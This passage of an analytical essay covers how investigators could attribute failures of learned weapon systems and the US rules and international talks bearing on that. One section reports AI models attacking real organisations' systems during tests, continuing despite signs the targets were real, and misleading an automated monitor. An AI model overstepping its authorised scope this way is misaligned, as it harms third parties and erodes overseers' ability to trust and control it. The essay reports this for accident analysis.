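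Another objection, from within AI research, is that telling the two kinds of failure apart matters less if one change can fix both. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the division between capability and goal failures sensible as a description of behaviour, but reports a repair that addresses both. The repair teaches an agent to judge better whether it can reach the targets it sets itself, which makes the agent more competent and less likely to pursue bad targets.

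These objections weaken the distinction much more as a verdict on a whole accident than as a way of checking each part. An inquiry that blamed the entire system for the silent jet would rightly ask who approved the envelope and why nobody noticed that the exercises contained no broken transponders. It would still have to tell the air force whether to buy a radar, record new tracks or change the threshold, and the tests described above give different results depending on which repair is needed. A single repair may fix both kinds of failure, but an inquiry cannot rely on finding one.

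Raji and Dobbe argue that a system's designers should not be the only people who decide what counts as an accident. Commanders would normally set the value of C_false in the threshold rule, but airline passengers might reasonably choose a much higher one after 290 people died aboard Iran Air Flight 655. If investigators check the threshold only against what commanders wanted, they may find that the network was specified and built correctly, and conclude that the deaths were acceptable.

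To tell the two kinds of failure apart, investigators also need a record of what the developers intended. D'Amour and colleagues recommend a "contract", an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave, such as "removing the IFF reply from a friendly track must not by itself change its label to missile". Investigators can then establish whether the network broke its specification or the specification was wrong. If the developers wrote nothing down, experiments can still show which rule the network followed and what would have changed it, but not whether anyone intended a different rule.

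## What would investigators of a learned weapon need, and do current rules provide it?

Investigators would need the exact version of the system that made the decision, the data it received, and a record of how its developers trained and tested it. They could then rerun the fatal decision, changing one thing at a time. US rules on autonomous weapons require thorough testing and some data collection, but the main public directive does not require anyone to keep what investigators would need to rerun a decision.

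### What past inquiries had to work with

The strongest findings about past accidents came from records that have close counterparts in a learned weapon.

| Evidence in a past inquiry | What it showed | Counterpart in a learned weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado ZG710's data recorder | How the jet was flying when the Patriot took it for a missile | The sensor data that reached the network |
| USS Vincennes's Aegis tapes | The airliner was climbing while the crew reported a descent | The network's confidence scores and what each screen displayed |
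| Patriot's classification criteria | They were too broad for Iraq | Training data, labels, objective and firing threshold |
| The program in the Dhahran battery | Its clock lost a third of a second in 100 hours | The exact weights and the software around them |
| Patriot's operational tests | The software had a history of misclassifying tracks | Test records, including the failures |
| Witnesses | What crews believed and what the Army had taught them | The same, plus developers and the people who labelled the data |

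Without such records, the cause can stay unknown, as it has for the Navy F/A-18 lost in 2003, when the Patriot battalion's recorders were not working.

The model version is the easiest item to lose, because retraining replaces a network's weights without changing its program. If an air force retrains the network in its batteries every month and keeps only the latest version, an inquiry that opens six weeks after a shootdown will test a different network from the one involved. The air force can easily prevent this by archiving every version and having each battery log a short digital fingerprint of the one it is running. The archive should also include the software around the network. If that software passes heights in feet to a network trained on metres, the network may mislabel an aircraft even though the network itself is sound.

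Investigators would need the network's confidence scores because a missile symbol looks the same whether the estimate was 51% or 99.9%. If a friendly jet was scored at 51%, a slightly stricter threshold would probably have saved it, but at 99.9% the cause is more likely to be the training data, the assumed ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft, or a bad input.

### What a replay can show

Investigators should first replay the decision unchanged, before drawing conclusions about the network. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input, so a different answer means that the record is incomplete or that something in the battery corrupted the data at the time.

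Investigators can then change the recorded inputs and rerun the network. Suppose it gave a diving jet that sent no IFF reply a 99% probability of being a missile. Adding a valid reply lowers the probability to 2%. Leaving the reply out and changing the dive to a level approach lowers it only to 97%. These results would show that the label depended on the missing reply and very little on the dive.

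Changing one input at a time can also mislead. Another network might label a jet a missile if it is either silent or diving. If the jet was doing both, adding a reply or levelling out the dive alone would not change the label, and an investigator might conclude that neither mattered. Only a replay with both changes would reveal the rule. A computer can quickly try all 32 combinations of five inputs with two settings each, but a camera image has far too many pixels for that, so investigators have to guess which features to alter.

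A replay is also less reliable for a weapon that moves. If a drone that turned right in the accident turns left in the replay, a simulator has to generate camera footage that was never recorded, so the investigators are partly testing the simulator. A crew's decision is even harder to rerun, because the people involved now know the outcome.

Even a perfect replay shows only what the network responded to. Investigators also need the training data to work out why it learned that response, and the written requirements to determine whether anyone wanted it. The tests that separate specification failures from capability failures need all three.

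### A civilian case: Anthropic's assessment

The AI developer Anthropic had to divide blame in this way in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covered three of the incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. The models had regularly described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic accepted that this was what they believed. By September, after closer study, Anthropic had concluded that the models also showed recklessness and biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing.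 It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

It drew on four kinds of evidence, and listed a weakness of each.

| Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The reasoning that the model wrote as it worked | Models do not write down everything that influences them |
| Answers to questions put to the model partway through a replay | The answers changed with the wording of the question |
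| Replays with edited evidence | The edits and simulated responses may not match the real setting |
| Tools that interpret the model's internal activity | One can invent explanations, and another only scores single words |

In replays from one point in the most serious incident, a run by Claude Mythos 5, added signs that the target was real raised how often the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. The two cases look alike from the outside, but Opus 4.7 needed better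 information about its permissions, while Mythos 5 mostly ignored the information it had.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. By the first test for distinguishing the two kinds of failure, the misconfiguration was therefore a capability failure in the set-up, much like the misaligned launcher in Tehran. But fixing the connection alone would not be enough, because the same conduct could cause harm through the next gap in isolation. There was also a specification failure, because none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The assessment mentions this but concentrates on the models' conduct.

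A radar classifier would give investigators less evidence than a language model does, because it writes no reasoning and cannot answer questions. Investigators would have only replay and interpretability tools, whose results Anthropic found harder to interpret. Replay should be much more conclusive for a classifier with a handful of inputs than it was for a language model that worked for hours. Interpretability tools cannot yet support a finding on their own. In the Mythos 5 case, they "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. Written reasoning can also mislead. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

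Anthropic was also investigating itself. It built the models, chose which replays to run, and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. In its favour, the September findings were harsher on its models than the July ones, and it published the full Mythos 5 transcript. It also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an outside investigation. The agreement was useful even before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found overlooked transcripts while preparing material for METR and then discovered the fourth incident. Armed forces usually investigate their own weapons too, but seldom publish the raw record.

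### How Directive 3000.09 defines a failure

The main US rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". It lists possible causes, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, coding errors and lost communications. The list also includes enemy action, such as jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the list repeats the 2012 version's.

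The list is sensible for a rule meant to prevent every kind of accident, but it does little to help an investigator tell causes apart. The phrase "intended or designed" covers both a failure caused by a cracked cable and the case of the Patriot that shot down ZG710, which performed as designed but not as anyone intended. The list also omits wrong criteria, badly chosen thresholds and gaps in the training data. If a network fails because its training data included no friendly aircraft without a transponder signal, there is no coding error, so the failure would probably count as an unanticipated situation. That label is too generous to the developers if they knew that transponders break.

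The definition of an "unintended engagement" is similarly ambiguous. The term means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The Patriot crew intended to hit the object on its screen, which it took for a missile. The definition covers that engagement only if "intend" refers to what the crew thought the object was, and the directive does not specify this.

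The directive also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing, but it gives no figure. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so somebody in the Pentagon should have to state how bad a wrongful launch is compared with a missed missile, and an inquiry would need to see that number.

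### Testing, changes and exemptions

Department of Defense rules require realistic tests of hardware and software against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the initial operational tests, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, decides what data to collect, and any change to the system requires further testing to check that critical safety features still work.

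Some of these provisions address problems seen in past accidents. The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the operational environment that require new tests. That rule would have covered Patriot's move, in 2003, from a war with many missiles to one with many friendly aircraft. Under the directive, technologies and data sources should also be auditable, and screens should give clear feedback on the system's status, which Gettysburg's crew lacked in 2024.

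The directive does not require a force to keep each model version, the inputs to each engagement or the means to replay it. Rapid reprogramming makes this gap more pressing because each correction creates another version. Other Pentagon rules or individual contracts may fill the gap, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

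Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a change to the algorithm, because retraining may change the weapon's behaviour without changing the program.

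Most of the weapons in past inquiries would probably have escaped that review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests. Software such as Maven, which recommends targets but belongs to no particular weapon, may fall outside the directive altogether, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon would require a new definition.

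The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on notice of these waivers, recorded in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to speed up AI adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for standard methods of testing AI and a classified annex.

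The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Reliability and robustness are measures of capability, or how well a system performs. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue "a given set of objectives", and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. None of these definitions covers whether the objectives are right for the situation. The required "validation" could, if testers interpret it as Boehm did.

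One clause of the memorandum would help investigators by requiring contracts or other measures to prevent suppliers from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not quietly replace the model that fired. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the term again. The definition covers degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks. It does not clearly cover a network that had the wrong threshold but performed exactly as it had in testing.

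More of this work now depends on a smaller test office. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The directive lets this office decide what data to collect from weapons in service, so a lack of staff could leave investigators with less evidence later.

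### Proposals for reporting incidents

The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 could fill some of the gaps. According to Liang, it would require weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic". For a rule-based weapon, the logic is a list of the criteria that a track met. For a learned one, the records would be of little use unless they included the weights, inputs and scores. The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the Pentagon would have to report autonomous-weapon incidents to Congress and give details of its safety testing.

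The House version is less specific about weapons but has its own reporting programme. According to a summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Pentagon would have to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation. The bill would also extend the rewritten policy to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, which would cover software such as Maven. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

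Such a repository should include near misses, because they are far more common than shootdowns and the witnesses survive. Crews as well as headquarters should be able to read it. Before both Dhahran and the 2003 shootdowns, warnings existed but did not reach the crews in time in a form they could use.

### The UN talks

No treaty requires armed forces to keep or share this kind of evidence, and none is close. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on limiting machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. The talks take place under a convention that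 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to open negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from Russia and the United States for the weaker text, which leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

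A treaty could set out who investigates weapon accidents and what investigators may see, as Annex 13 does for airliners. It would also have to cover military decisions, which the PS752 investigation largely left out.

### The military's objections

Armed forces have good reasons not to publish how their weapons recognise targets. An enemy who knew a classifier's rules could disguise a missile as a friendly jet. Secrecy justifies restricting access to the evidence, but investigators should still collect it. Those with security clearances can examine the weights and training data, and a government can publish the cause without the details. In its public summary on ZG710, Britain disclosed that Patriot's missile criteria were too broad but did not give the numbers. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot check a secret inquiry, and a government can withhold the findings, as the Pentagon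 has so far done with its report on the Minab strike.

Data volume is a weaker objection to recording tracks than to recording raw sensor signals. If a battery stored 400 bytes a second for each track and followed each one for five minutes, records of 40,000 flights would take up 4.8 gigabytes, less than a cheap memory card holds. A raw radar signal at 100 megabytes a second would fill 8.6 terabytes a day. The battery could keep the last two hours of signal, about 720 gigabytes, and save them permanently whenever a crew fires. It should also save them when a crew rejects a missile label, so that records of near misses aren't lost.

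Someone then has to search the archive. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and a first automated pass cut these by 98%, to 9.2 million for a model to review. This suggests that volume alone need not prevent an inquiry. However, the company's earlier and much smaller search had missed an incident, so a clean result from an automated search does not prove that nothing happened.

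The most serious objection is exposure to an enemy. If a drone carrying its own weights and logs crashes in hostile territory, whoever recovers it can test the network until they find what fools it. A weapon that transmits its logs by radio may give away its position. Encryption helps protect the data on a captured weapon. The training data and test records can also stay at home if the weapon carries a fingerprint of its model version, but it still needs the weights to work. Batteries and ships can store their logs locally and send them later. A missile that destroys itself must send its data to the launcher before impact or lose it, so some engagements will always leave a less complete record.

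An enemy might also cause accidents on purpose. In a letter to the Pentagon about the planned rewrite, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that foreign adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, since the United States might lose access to an ally's bases or airspace after a single shootdown. A public list of past failures would help such an adversary choose a method. Without recordings of what the sensors received, investigators could not tell whether an enemy had fooled the network or its developers had trained it badly, and so would not know whether it needed protection against spoofing or new training data.
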